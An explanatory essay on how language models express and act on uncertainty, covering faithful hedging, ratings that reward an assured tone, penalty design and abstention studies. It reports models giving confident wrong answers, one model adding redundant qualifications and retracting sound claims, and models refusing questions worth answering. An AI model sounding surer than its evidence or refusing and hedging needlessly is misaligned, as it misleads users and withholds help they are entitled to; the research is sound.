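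The best reply to both groups of critics is to have the model treat each part of a political question differently, instead of classifying the whole topic as settled or open. Such a question usually contains some factual claims that nobody seriously disputes, others on which the evidence is mixed, and a choice between values.

### Taking a minimum wage question apart

Suppose someone asks a model whether their state should raise its minimum wage from $12 to $15 an hour. The model should state without hedging that workers on $12 who keep their jobs and hours would earn 25% more, because this is arithmetic.

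Economists disagree on the empirical question of how many people would lose their jobs. A model can give a range and describe how strong the evidence is. Developers could train it to do this with the methods described earlier for forecasts and scientific evidence, subject to the same limits.

The remaining part is how to weigh the gains against the losses. Take 100 workers who earn $12, and suppose x of them lose their jobs. The others gain 3(100 − x) dollars an hour between them, and those who lose their jobs lose 12x. Someone who thinks that a dollar lost this way matters v times as much as a dollar gained will favour the rise if 3(100 − x) is greater than 12xv, which means

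v < (100 − x)/(4x)

| Jobs lost per 100 | Total gain per hour | Total loss per hour | Favour the rise if v is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $297 | $12 | 24.8 |
| 3 | $291 | $36 | 8.1 |
| 10 | $270 | $120 | 2.3 |
| 20 | $240 | $240 | 1.0 |

A model can be calibrated about which row is closest to the truth, because evidence can show that, but no evidence can show what v should be. If everyone agreed that three workers in 100 would lose their jobs, a person with a v of 5 would favour the rise and one with a v of 10 would oppose it. But the facts still matter a great deal, because both would favour the rise if the figure were one in 100 and oppose it if it were ten. A model that answered only that "people have different values" would leave out the information most likely to change their minds.

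The separation isn't perfectly clean. The sum leaves out customers who pay higher prices, owners who earn less, and people who think a legal minimum is right or wrong regardless of the totals. Choosing what to include is a judgement, and TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* makes a similar complaint about ChatGPT, that including or excluding information is an editorial decision. A model can't include everything, but it can reduce the problem by naming what it left out.

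OpenAI's published example of a balanced answer, on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, doesn't separate the factual and moral parts of the question very well. It says that higher taxes can raise significant revenue and that opponents think they could discourage investment, but not how large or likely either effect is. A similar answer about the minimum wage would be "it could raise pay, but it could cost jobs", which is true of almost any rise. A more useful answer would tell the person that workers who keep their jobs would earn, say, a quarter more, and how widely estimates of job losses vary. It would then explain that the choice depends on how much weight the person gives to those who would lose their jobs.

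## Expressing doubt in ordinary sentences

Chatbot users mostly read sentences, not percentages, so they judge how sure a model is from its wording. They rely especially on hedges, which are words or phrases that weaken a claim, such as "probably" or "some studies suggest". The confidence rewards described earlier train a number. Wording is harder to train because a sentence has no exact value of q, and because a developer first has to decide whether the wording should match the facts or the model's internal confidence.

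### Matching the words to the model's own confidence

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) call a model's wording faithful if it sounds as sure as the model is internally.

The method estimates a model's internal confidence in a sentence by having the model answer the same question 20 more times. A second model compares each new answer with the sentence and scores it 1 if the two are consistent, 0 if they conflict and 0.5 if it can't tell. The average score is the internal confidence, g. Another model rates how decisive the sentence sounds, q, from 0 to 1. An answer's faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between q and g over its sentences.

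Suppose a model writes that a minor painter was born in 1871, and 14 of the 20 new answers agree while six give other years, so its internal confidence is 0.7. "She was born in 1871" sounds fully certain, so it scores 0.7. "She was probably born in 1871" scores 1 if the judge rates its decisiveness at 0.7. Liu and colleagues give equal weight to each part of the model's range of internal confidence when they average over a whole question set. Otherwise a model that was usually sure could score well by always sounding sure.

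Training starts by having the model write a numerical confidence after each sentence. The reward is 1 − (q − g)², averaged over the sentences, where q − g is the difference between the model's stated and internal confidence. RLCR uses the same squared error, but with the answer key in place of internal confidence. Smaller rewards encourage correct answers, confidence that fits the facts, and the right format.

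The metacognitive feedback rewards the model for judging its own performance. After answering, the model predicts how faithful its numbers are. If F is the share of sentences whose number is within 0.10 of the internal confidence, and P is the model's prediction of F, then

Z = 1 − (P − F)²

When an answer's faithfulness reward is above its group's average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. Suppose two answers are both 0.5 above average and every number in them is within 0.10, so F = 1. If the model predicted 0.9 for one and 0.2 for the other, the advantages become 1.00 and 0.68. Training doesn't apply this multiplier to answers below the average, so an accurate prediction can't make up for an unfaithful answer.

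Finally, a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrites the answer using hedges that fit each number. A developer can therefore change the style without retraining, but the trained model doesn't write the hedges itself.

Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions from one set of trivia and tested on ten sets, including mathematics and science.

| | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score of internal confidence |
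|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Without the feedback | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| With the feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| With the feedback, rewritten in words | 0.82 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Without the feedback | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| With the feedback | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
| With the feedback, rewritten in words | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
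| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 69% | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 78% | 0.15 |

(The rows for trained models measure the written numbers unless they say "in words". The other rows measure wording, and those models had a prompt asking them to hedge when unsure.)

The rewriting step loses very little. Human judges also preferred the rewritten answers in about 96% of comparisons with answers from an earlier fine-tuning method, which tended to repeat the same hedges.

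The paper reports that the feedback improves results by up to 63%. That figure is for Qwen, which became slightly less faithful when trained without the feedback. Such training often produced gibberish, so the feedback may have helped partly by making training more stable. For Llama, the improvement was 9%.

The scores also look better than they are, because a model with constant confidence can score above the 0.5 that Liu and colleagues give for it. Their figure is right only for a model that always sounds certain, or never does. If internal confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that sounds half-sure of everything is off by 0.25 on average and scores 0.75. GPT-5 and Gemini scored below that. The trained models scored less than 0.1 above it, though their numbers followed internal confidence at both ends of the scale, which constant wording can't do.

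### Faithful wording can still be wrong

Suppose many websites have copied the same wrong birth year for the painter, 1871 instead of the 1874 in the museum's records. The model answers 1871 in 19 of 20 attempts, so its internal confidence, q, is 0.95, and "she was almost certainly born in 1871" is faithful to that confidence. If the model is right on only half of such questions, p is 0.5. The model could then have a perfect faithfulness score and still be badly overconfident.

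Something like this happened to Llama. The feedback raised its faithfulness from 0.77 to 0.84, but the Brier score of its internal confidence worsened from 0.20 to 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 50%. Its words matched its internal confidence fairly well, but that confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. Qwen improved on both measures, so the two goals don't always conflict.

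A model's internal confidence is also a poor guide to the strength of the scientific evidence. If a model writes "magnesium improves sleep" in all 20 attempts, wording faithful to its confidence would state the claim without hedging. A good answer would say that magnesium "possibly" improves sleep because the trials disagree, and it would state that disagreement plainly, since the model can be completely sure of it. Rewarding a model for matching its wording to its repeated answers can't teach it to do this.

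Even when a model has the right probability, it may choose the wrong words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions and asked them to pick one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and a second phrase for how uncertain the prediction was. The models usually picked the same phrases when asked again, but stronger phrases didn't reliably go with higher numbers, especially for uncertainty. Supplying the summary figures directly didn't fix this, so the difficulty seems to lie in choosing the words. Most of the models were small, but the study also included GPT-5.4. The result supports giving a model a fixed list of hedges for each number, as Liu and colleagues did.

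### Why ratings favour an assured tone

Learning from human ratings, as noted earlier, can reward an assured tone whether or not the answer is right. A typical reward model assumes that raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards. Suppose raters see the same answer in an assured and a hedged version, can't check it, and choose the assured one 55% of the time. The reward model then learns to give the assured version ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, more reward, whatever the value of p.

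GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can magnify a slight preference. In a group containing only these two versions, a reward gap of 0.02 has the same effect as a gap of 2.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults a chatbot's answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were badly wrong. One advised watering a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose five times too high. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers had assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

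People rated the accuracy of answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers marked as high-confidence averaged 3.77, and low-confidence ones averaged 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so sounding sure raised ratings as much as being right did. The researchers found no sign that this increase was smaller for wrong answers. A model trained on such ratings could therefore improve its score as much by no longer expressing doubt as by correcting its errors.

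This is indirect evidence about training. The participants rated one answer each instead of choosing between two, and most of the signs were labels or percentages, not hedges in the text. The effect was also small compared with the variation between people.

Raters who can check the answer should behave differently. When Warren and colleagues revealed whether the chatbot had been right, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points for right answers and fell by 1.42 for wrong ones. Overall, trust fell more among people who had seen high confidence (by 0.57, against 0.41), although this may be mostly because they started with more trust. If a question has a correct answer, giving it to raters would therefore remove much of the advantage of an assured tone.

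### Too few hedges, and too many

If training favours confidence, models should often sound sure when they are wrong. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Wrong with Confidence*, using 142 factual questions and five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked each question in full and again with a vital detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two of the researchers then marked the answers and coded their wording.

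The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge. They hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of answers) than when they were right (11.1%), but the difference was little help to a reader. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. As a predictor of whether an answer was correct, the wording had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance (0.5).

When the detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. Their error rate rose from 39% to 52%, but they hedged their wrong answers only slightly more often (27% of the time, up from 22%), a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of 471 answers named the person or thing the model had assumed, or mentioned that something was missing. "If you mean Geronimo, he was Apache" would have been more useful than "probably Apache", because it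 shows the reader what the answer depends on.

The 75.3% figure probably overstates the problem. Sadi and colleagues counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but put "likely" and "generally" in the same category as plain statements. Only 2.1% of wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". The system prompt also asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. The AUROC is less open to the first objection because it uses all three levels of wording, but it still depends on how the researchers assigned words to those levels.

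Models can also hedge too much. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from pre-ChatGPT computer science papers to hold up under peer review. Another model counted the qualifications that the original paragraph didn't support.

In paragraphs analysing results, the authors' own text and GPT-4o's revisions both had 0.04 such qualifications per 100 words. Claude Opus 5.5's revisions had 0.08, GPT-5.5's had 0.47 and GPT-6 Astra's had 1.30. Across all paragraphs, GPT-6 Astra retracted 7.9% of the authors' claims, while no other model retracted more than 1%. In one case, readability scores in the paper confirmed that some summaries were simpler, but GPT-6 Astra wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification".

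The prompt strongly affected how much the models qualified their claims. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, every model kept qualifications near the level of the originals. Asking for a scientifically accurate paragraph produced many more, and asking the model to address a reviewer's likely concerns produced the most. The evidence in the paragraph was the same each time, so the extra doubt came from the request.

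GPT-6 Astra was fairly good at spotting overstated claims, but it also added doubts that gave a careful reader no new information. Two PhD students checked 58 claims against the full papers, concentrating on those GPT-6 Astra appeared to have retracted. They agreed that 28 of its changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. They also checked 60 added qualifications, most of them GPT-6 Astra's, and agreed that 36 were redundant and 16 were warranted.

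In the same study, graders didn't always prefer confidence. Two AI reviewers scored the revised paragraphs out of 10, and the overall score fell by 0.82 on average when another model removed only the unsupported qualifications. Lost content may explain part of the fall, which was larger when more words were removed. But four human readers found GPT-6 Astra's polished versions easier to read than those that addressed a reviewer's concerns (5.75 against 5.05 out of 7), and thought the authors sounded less certain in the latter.

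Using scores from AI reviewers like these as the reward could therefore train a model to hedge too much. Ratings from people who can't check the facts could have the opposite effect. Liao and colleagues warn against using such reviewer scores to train a model to revise text unless someone also checks the qualifications against the evidence.

The two studies tested different models, one with short factual questions and the other with academic prose, so neither establishes how often chatbots hedge in general. A developer might instead ask an AI agent to question a model and report when the model hedges, but such reports need checking. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this kind of search in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*. One of their five tasks was to find when a model responds without hedging words.

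Across the five tasks, when agents relied on their own judgement, an estimated 40% to 95% of the patterns they reported were false, depending on the method. Adding a statistical test brought that share close to the 10% target, but it also meant finding about a third fewer real patterns. A new method that can adjust how many patterns it tests recovered some of that loss. The same caution applies to people who test chatbots by hand, because a few overconfident answers about vaccines or immigration don't show that a model is usually overconfident on those topics.

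Repeated questioning gives better evidence. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The first report covers 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, and several described rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

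Adding "probably" to an answer wouldn't fix a missing date or condition. Someone in Scotland who asks about a rule that applies only in England needs the words "in England". Full Fact's criteria include communicating uncertainty, but these findings are more about such omissions than about tone. In a trial that asked chatbots about false claims circulating online, Full Fact identified 39 major errors in five months. Most of the models it asked said that an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window was real. Some chatbots corrected their errors days later, which is little help to someone who had already read a confident answer.

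### What readers make of confidence

Even well-calibrated wording helps only if readers understand it. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, aged 16 to 29, and found they understood "confidence" in very different ways. Some took a percentage as the chance the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

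These readings lead to different behaviour. If a long answer is marked "85% confident", someone who thinks 85% of it is accurate may look for the faulty part, while someone who thinks the chatbot has already checked it may not look at all. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is, but they show that a calibrated number can still mislead.

In the large experiment, the chatbot's stated confidence affected people's ratings much less than it would have if they had taken it at face value. One version of the display used 85% for high confidence and 30% for low. Taken at face value, those figures would have led to ratings of very roughly 4.4 and 2.2 on a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). The actual gap between ratings for high and low confidence, averaged over all the displays, was 0.15. People may have relied on their own knowledge or distrusted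 the chatbot's stated confidence. The experiment can't show how they would respond to a chatbot whose confidence had proved reliable, because each person saw only one answer.

People initially trusted answers with a plain "high" or "low" label slightly more than answers with a percentage, although most of the interviewees had said they preferred percentages. The differences between displays disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

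In a separate survey of 1,000 US users, one of the least common ways to check an answer was to ask the chatbot how confident it was. People more often searched online or looked at the sources. Warren and colleagues suggest explaining what a confidence score means and what it is based on. One interviewee wanted the chatbot to highlight the doubtful parts of an answer.

A model can express much of its doubt in ordinary sentences, without a score. "I'm 60% confident that magnesium improves sleep" leaves readers to guess where the number came from. Saying that one trial found a benefit but the studies disagree tells readers why the model is unsure and gives them something to check.

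## What should change when a mistake costs more, and what models do

When studies of magnesium disagree, whether someone should rely on it also depends on what they would lose if it didn't work. In the 1950s, philosophers of science argued about whether the scientist who weighs the evidence or the person who acts on it should take that loss into account. Developers face much the same choice when they decide what to reward in training.

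### Should the scientist count the cost?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, started from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A tester should be very confident before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but can be less confident when checking a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles. Rudner argued that researchers make the same judgement when they choose a significance level, and he quoted a statistics textbook's remark that there is nothing sacred about the usual levels.

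Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses. For example, the same evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus might justify giving it to pet monkeys but not to children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will therefore serve either the vet or the doctor badly. Jeffrey wanted the scientist to give both the same probability and let each weigh the consequences of being wrong. The argument is even stronger for a general scientific law, which people use in many decisions where the consequences of a mistake differ widely.

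Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and that accepting this hypothesis also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered Rudner's argument one of the most serious objections to his view. He also conceded that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis, and that physics books list Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability. He thought these difficulties might defeat his own proposal but wouldn't vindicate Rudner's.

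Rudner's rejoinder shows that someone has to decide when an estimate is good enough to report. If children will get the vaccine, the scientist has a good reason to test more samples first, but not to report 80% when the evidence supports 90%. The extra samples could move the probability either way. A model could likewise search for longer before answering a high-stakes question and still report the confidence its evidence supports.

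Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Her case rests partly on the form in which scientists have to communicate. On the IPCC's confidence scale, for example, an author whose confidence falls between "medium" and "high" has to pick one, and might reasonably consider which mistake would be worse. A chatbot choosing between "possibly" and "probably" is in the same position, so stakes may legitimately have a small influence on its wording even if they should have none on q.

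Some later philosophers went further than Rudner and argued that stakes affect knowledge itself. Jason Stanley defended this view in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) with the example of Hannah, who remembers that her bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. Stanley argues that this memory is enough for her to know the bank will be open this Saturday if it hardly matters when she deposits her wages, but not if she has a large bill to cover by Monday. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath reached a similar view by arguing that people can properly act on what they know. If the risk is too great for Hannah to act as though the bank will be open, she doesn't know that it will be.

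The main objection is that the bill has nothing to do with the bank's opening hours. If stakes affected knowledge, two people with identical memories could differ in what they know because one of them owes money, and Hannah could gain knowledge about the bank just by finding another way to pay. Critics prefer to say that she knows in both cases but ought to check when a mistake would have serious consequences. For a language model, this dispute mainly affects when to write "I know". Both sides can agree that the bank is, say, 90% likely to be open and that Hannah should check if she has a bill to pay.

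### Two ways to weight a penalty

A developer who wants a model to be more careful with dangerous questions might increase the penalties on those questions. What the model learns depends on which penalties the developer increases.

Suppose the developer multiplies a question's whole Brier loss by a weight w. The expected loss becomes

w × [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

and its slope is 2w(q − p), which is still zero at q = p. An honest number remains the best one. The weight only makes miscalibration on, say, drug doses count for more in training than miscalibration on film trivia.

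Two details of reinforcement learning can undermine this weighting. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for answers to the same question. Those answers all have the same weight, so the division cancels it out, and the developer needs the version of GRPO without that step. In a reward like RLCR's, the weight must multiply both the point for a right answer and the squared-error penalty. If the developer multiplies only the penalty by 5, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 − 5 × 0.24 = −0.6 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence.

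Now suppose the developer multiplies only the penalty for wrong answers, by k. This may seem the more natural choice, since wrong answers are what cause the harm. The expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + k(1 − p)q²

Setting the slope to zero gives

q = p / (p + k(1 − p))

With p = 0.9 and k = 5, the best number to state is 0.9/1.4, or 64%. This is the same as dividing the true odds, 9 to 1, by the penalty of 5.

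| Penalty multiplier k | Best report if p = 50% | If p = 90% | If p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 17% | 64% | 95% |
| 20 | 5% | 31% | 83% |

Users won't know k, which would vary from question to question, so they couldn't multiply the stated odds by it to recover the original ones. A dose that is 90% likely to be right would be given a lower confidence (64%) than a piece of film trivia that is 70% likely to be right.

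The distorted number is above 50% exactly when p is above k/(1 + k). If an error loses k times what a right answer gains, that is the threshold above which answering is worthwhile on average. The number therefore works as a recommendation about whether to act, with 50% as the cut-off, but it can mislead because it looks like a probability.

### A dose question, and one where silence also does harm

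Suppose a carer asks an app for the maximum daily dose of a medicine, and the model's answer has a 90% chance of being right. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −5, and telling the carer to read the leaflet scores 0. The expected score for answering is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the app should answer. If the chance of being right were below 5/6, or about 83%, it should refer the carer to the leaflet instead.

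If the developer weighted the whole loss, the model states 90%, which is above the app's 83% cut-off, so the app shows the answer. If the developer multiplied only the penalty for errors by 5, the model states 64% and the app withholds an answer that was worth giving. Because the danger now affects both the model's number and the app's cut-off, the stated odds exceed 5 to 1 only when the true odds exceed 25 to 1. This raises the real threshold from 83% to 96%.

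If the patient is a small child and the penalty for an error is 20, the model's confidence in the dose is still 90%. But the expected score for answering is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so the app should send the carer to the leaflet.

Silence isn't always free, though. Imagine that someone has missed a dose of an epilepsy drug late on a Sunday night and asks whether to take it now. A right answer is again worth 1 and a wrong one costs 5, but no answer costs 3, because the person will have to guess. Suppose the model has only a 60% chance of being right. Answering is worth 0.6 − 2 = −1.4, which is bad but better than −3. In general, a model should answer when

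p > L / (L + G)

where L is how much worse a wrong answer is than silence, and G is how much better a right answer is than silence. In the dose example, L is 5 and G is 1, so the threshold is 83%. For the missed dose, L is 2 and G is 4, and the threshold is only 33%. A model that had learned to refuse whenever a question sounded medical would get this case wrong.

A model usually has more options than answering or staying silent. If it can give the number of a night-time pharmacy line, and doing so is worth −0.5, it should give the number when it is 60% confident in its own answer and answer the question itself only when it is more than 75% confident.

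### When the prompt states the payoffs

Arithmetic like this is easy for a modern language model. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do it when given the payoffs, using two models each from the GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 families. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with four options, told the model the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal (always 0), and instructed it to score as high as it could.

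In an extreme version, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never raise the score. Yet on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, the models refused to answer only 6% to 42% of the time. They also refused some questions when a right answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, although even a random guess was then worth 1.25 points on average.

Wu and colleagues suspected that the models could do each part of the task but failed to combine the parts. To test this, they replaced the science with a gamble on which of four boxes to open, keeping the payoffs the same. When the models had nothing to gain from opening a box, they declined to open one 93% to 99% of the time.

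The proposed remedy splits the task into three requests. The first asks the model only for its answer, with no mention of points. The second shows it the question and that answer and asks how likely the answer is to be right. The third gives it that estimate and the payoffs and asks whether to answer or refuse. The table shows the six models' average score on GPQA, out of a maximum of 1.

| | Right +1, wrong −8 | Right +1, wrong −4 | Right +4, wrong −1 | Right +8, wrong −1 |
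|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs not mentioned | −3.66 | −1.59 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Payoffs stated | −3.47 | −1.52 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Three separate requests | −1.31 | −0.94 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Refusing everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stating the payoffs barely helped. Separating the requests helped a good deal when the penalty for errors was large, but listing the same steps in a single prompt didn't (−3.43 at the harshest penalty). With separate requests, the models worked out the expected value far more often. Without that calculation, a model could go wrong even when its estimate was good. In one output, a model that was 95% confident reasoned that losing 8 points outweighed gaining 1, but answering had an expected value of 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 points.

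Even with the remedy, the models scored worse on hard science questions than if they had refused them all, and GPT-4o's scores suggest why. With separate requests, it scored −0.05 when the penalty for an error was 8 points but −1.12 when the penalty was only 4. Under those penalties, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 89% and 80%, respectively. GPT-4o's scores would make sense if its confidence usually fell between those thresholds, so that it refused almost every question under the harsher penalty and answered most under the milder one. In that case, it was applying the thresholds correctly, but its confidence was far above its actual accuracy of about 52%.

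When Wu and colleagues' second request showed the model its chosen letter without the reasoning behind it, the model's confidence was better calibrated, and the final score improved in 10 of 12 comparisons. Rereading its own reasoning may make a model overconfident.

When guessing was the better strategy, the separate requests lowered scores slightly because the models kept refusing questions they should have guessed at. Wu and colleagues suggest removing the option to refuse in such cases. That works if the developer knows the rewards and penalties in advance, but then the developer is deciding whether to guess instead of the model.

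### As penalties rise

All six of those models date from 2024. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and raised the penalty for a wrong answer in steps up to 100 points. At that maximum penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure.

When the penalty for a mistake rose, the models still answered almost every question, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Wang and colleagues count the unchanged confidence as a second failure, but it was correct, because stated confidence should reflect how likely an answer is to be right, whatever the penalty. The models should instead have declined to answer more often.

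The researchers then had a program decide whether to answer or refuse by comparing each model's stated confidence with the threshold implied by the penalty. The table gives results for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 points and above. Scores are adjusted for the size of the penalty, and a model that refuses every question scores 0.

| | Average stated confidence | ECE | Decisions that matched its confidence | Score, model decides | Score, program decides |
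|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.50 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 0.58 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.48 | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | 0.47 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 0.84 | 15% | −0.85 | −0.17 |

GPT-5-mini's decisions about whether to answer matched its stated confidence only about a quarter of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when making this decision made almost no difference.

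It is doubtful that the models had useful confidence on these questions, though Wang and colleagues conclude that they often did and failed to use it. Even a penalty of 10 calls for 91% confidence, so the program must have scored well mostly by refusing. It would have let through very few answers from GPT-5-nano, whose average confidence was 51%. None of the ten models scored above zero even with the program's help, so a program that ignored confidence and refused every question would have done at least as well. The result does show that the models ignored the penalty, but with an ECE of around 0.5 or higher, it is much less clear that their confidence was a good basis for deciding when to answer.

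### Turning a model's confidence up and down

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that confidence plays a large part in a model's decision to abstain, although the results above might suggest it plays none. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple choice and first had each model answer without the option to abstain. They corrected the probability the model gave to its chosen option with a temperature, as described earlier. Then they asked the same questions again with abstention as a fifth option.

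GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. Its confidence from the first round was the best predictor of which ones, about ten times as strong as a question's difficulty, its wording, or how easily a search could find relevant text. When its confidence was 77%, GPT-4o abstained about half the time. But confidence alone left most of the variation in abstention unexplained, and accuracy on the questions GPT-4o chose to answer rose only from 64% to 69%.

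A correlation like this doesn't prove that confidence causes abstention, so Kumaran and colleagues intervened. They used Gemma 3 27B, an open model, because the method needs access to a model's internal activity. They averaged that activity over 25 questions on which Gemma was confident, then subtracted the average over 25 on which it wasn't. The result is a direction that corresponds to being more confident. They then added this direction, or its reverse, to Gemma's internal activity while it worked on 500 other questions.

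With no intervention, Gemma abstained 28% of the time. Pushing it towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and pushing it towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%. The researchers estimated that about two-thirds of the effect came from shifting probability between the real answers and the abstention option, and about a quarter from changing how Gemma turned a given level of confidence into a decision.

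The effect is large, but somewhat less surprising given how they built the direction. They sorted questions by how far Gemma's confidence in its best answer exceeded the probability it gave to abstaining. The direction therefore probably captures some inclination to abstain as well as confidence in the answer, and adding that inclination would change the abstention rate whether or not confidence was the cause.

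In the last part of the study, Kumaran and colleagues gave the model a threshold from 0% to 100% and told it to abstain if its confidence was lower. The model abstained more often as the threshold rose. The researchers then estimated how many points the threshold had to rise to cancel the effect of a one-point rise in confidence. For a model that compared the two numbers directly, the answer would be 1.

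| | Weight on its own confidence |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 |

Only Gemma gave its confidence too little weight. GPT-4o gave its confidence nearly twice the proper weight, but had a strong general tendency to abstain. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about 46%.

GPT-4o also shifted very gradually from answering to abstaining as the threshold rose. The fitted values imply that, when 80% confident, it would abstain about 24% of the time at a 10% threshold and 80% of the time at a 90% threshold. Following the instruction exactly would give 0% and 100%. Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of all questions at the 10% threshold. With four options, confidence in the best one can hardly fall below 25%, so essentially all of those abstentions violated the instruction.

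### Declining the right questions, but not the right number

These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Kumaran and colleagues mainly studied which questions a model declines, and found that they are mostly the ones it is less sure about. Wang and colleagues found that the number of questions declined stays about the same as the penalty for errors rises. A model can rank its answers fairly sensibly and still set the cut-off for answering in the wrong place, or fail to move it when the penalty changes.

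The prompts differed too. Kumaran and colleagues told the model to choose an answer, silently rate it and compare the rating with a threshold, and they described abstaining as a chance to consult an all-knowing adviser. Wang and colleagues stated a penalty and left the model to work out the threshold. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time at thresholds below 80%, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. They also excluded a Llama model that rarely abstained. Their results therefore describe how models abstain when given a prompt that gets them to do so, and a developer can't assume that an ordinary prompt will.

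Other experiments suggest that much of the failure occurs after a model has estimated how likely its answer is to be correct. Moon showed small open models their own answers, stated the probability that each was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. The average rose to 0.18 when Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that models gamble better than they judge their own answers. Some models seem to have given their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability, so the version that included answers isn't a pure test of whether they can apply a rule.

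*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes a similar gap in games. The researchers used three models' internal activity to decode the models' estimates of hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy, then calculated the best move given those estimates. The calculated moves earned more than the models' own play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B would have achieved 96% of the improvement possible with perfect information if it had acted on its decoded estimates.

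A developer therefore has two faults to look for. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) points out that a model can act on stated probabilities that are badly wrong, or state good probabilities and act against them. GPT-4o seemed to have the first fault on the science questions, once Wu and colleagues had split up the task. Making such a model follow its stated probabilities more closely would do little good until those probabilities improved.

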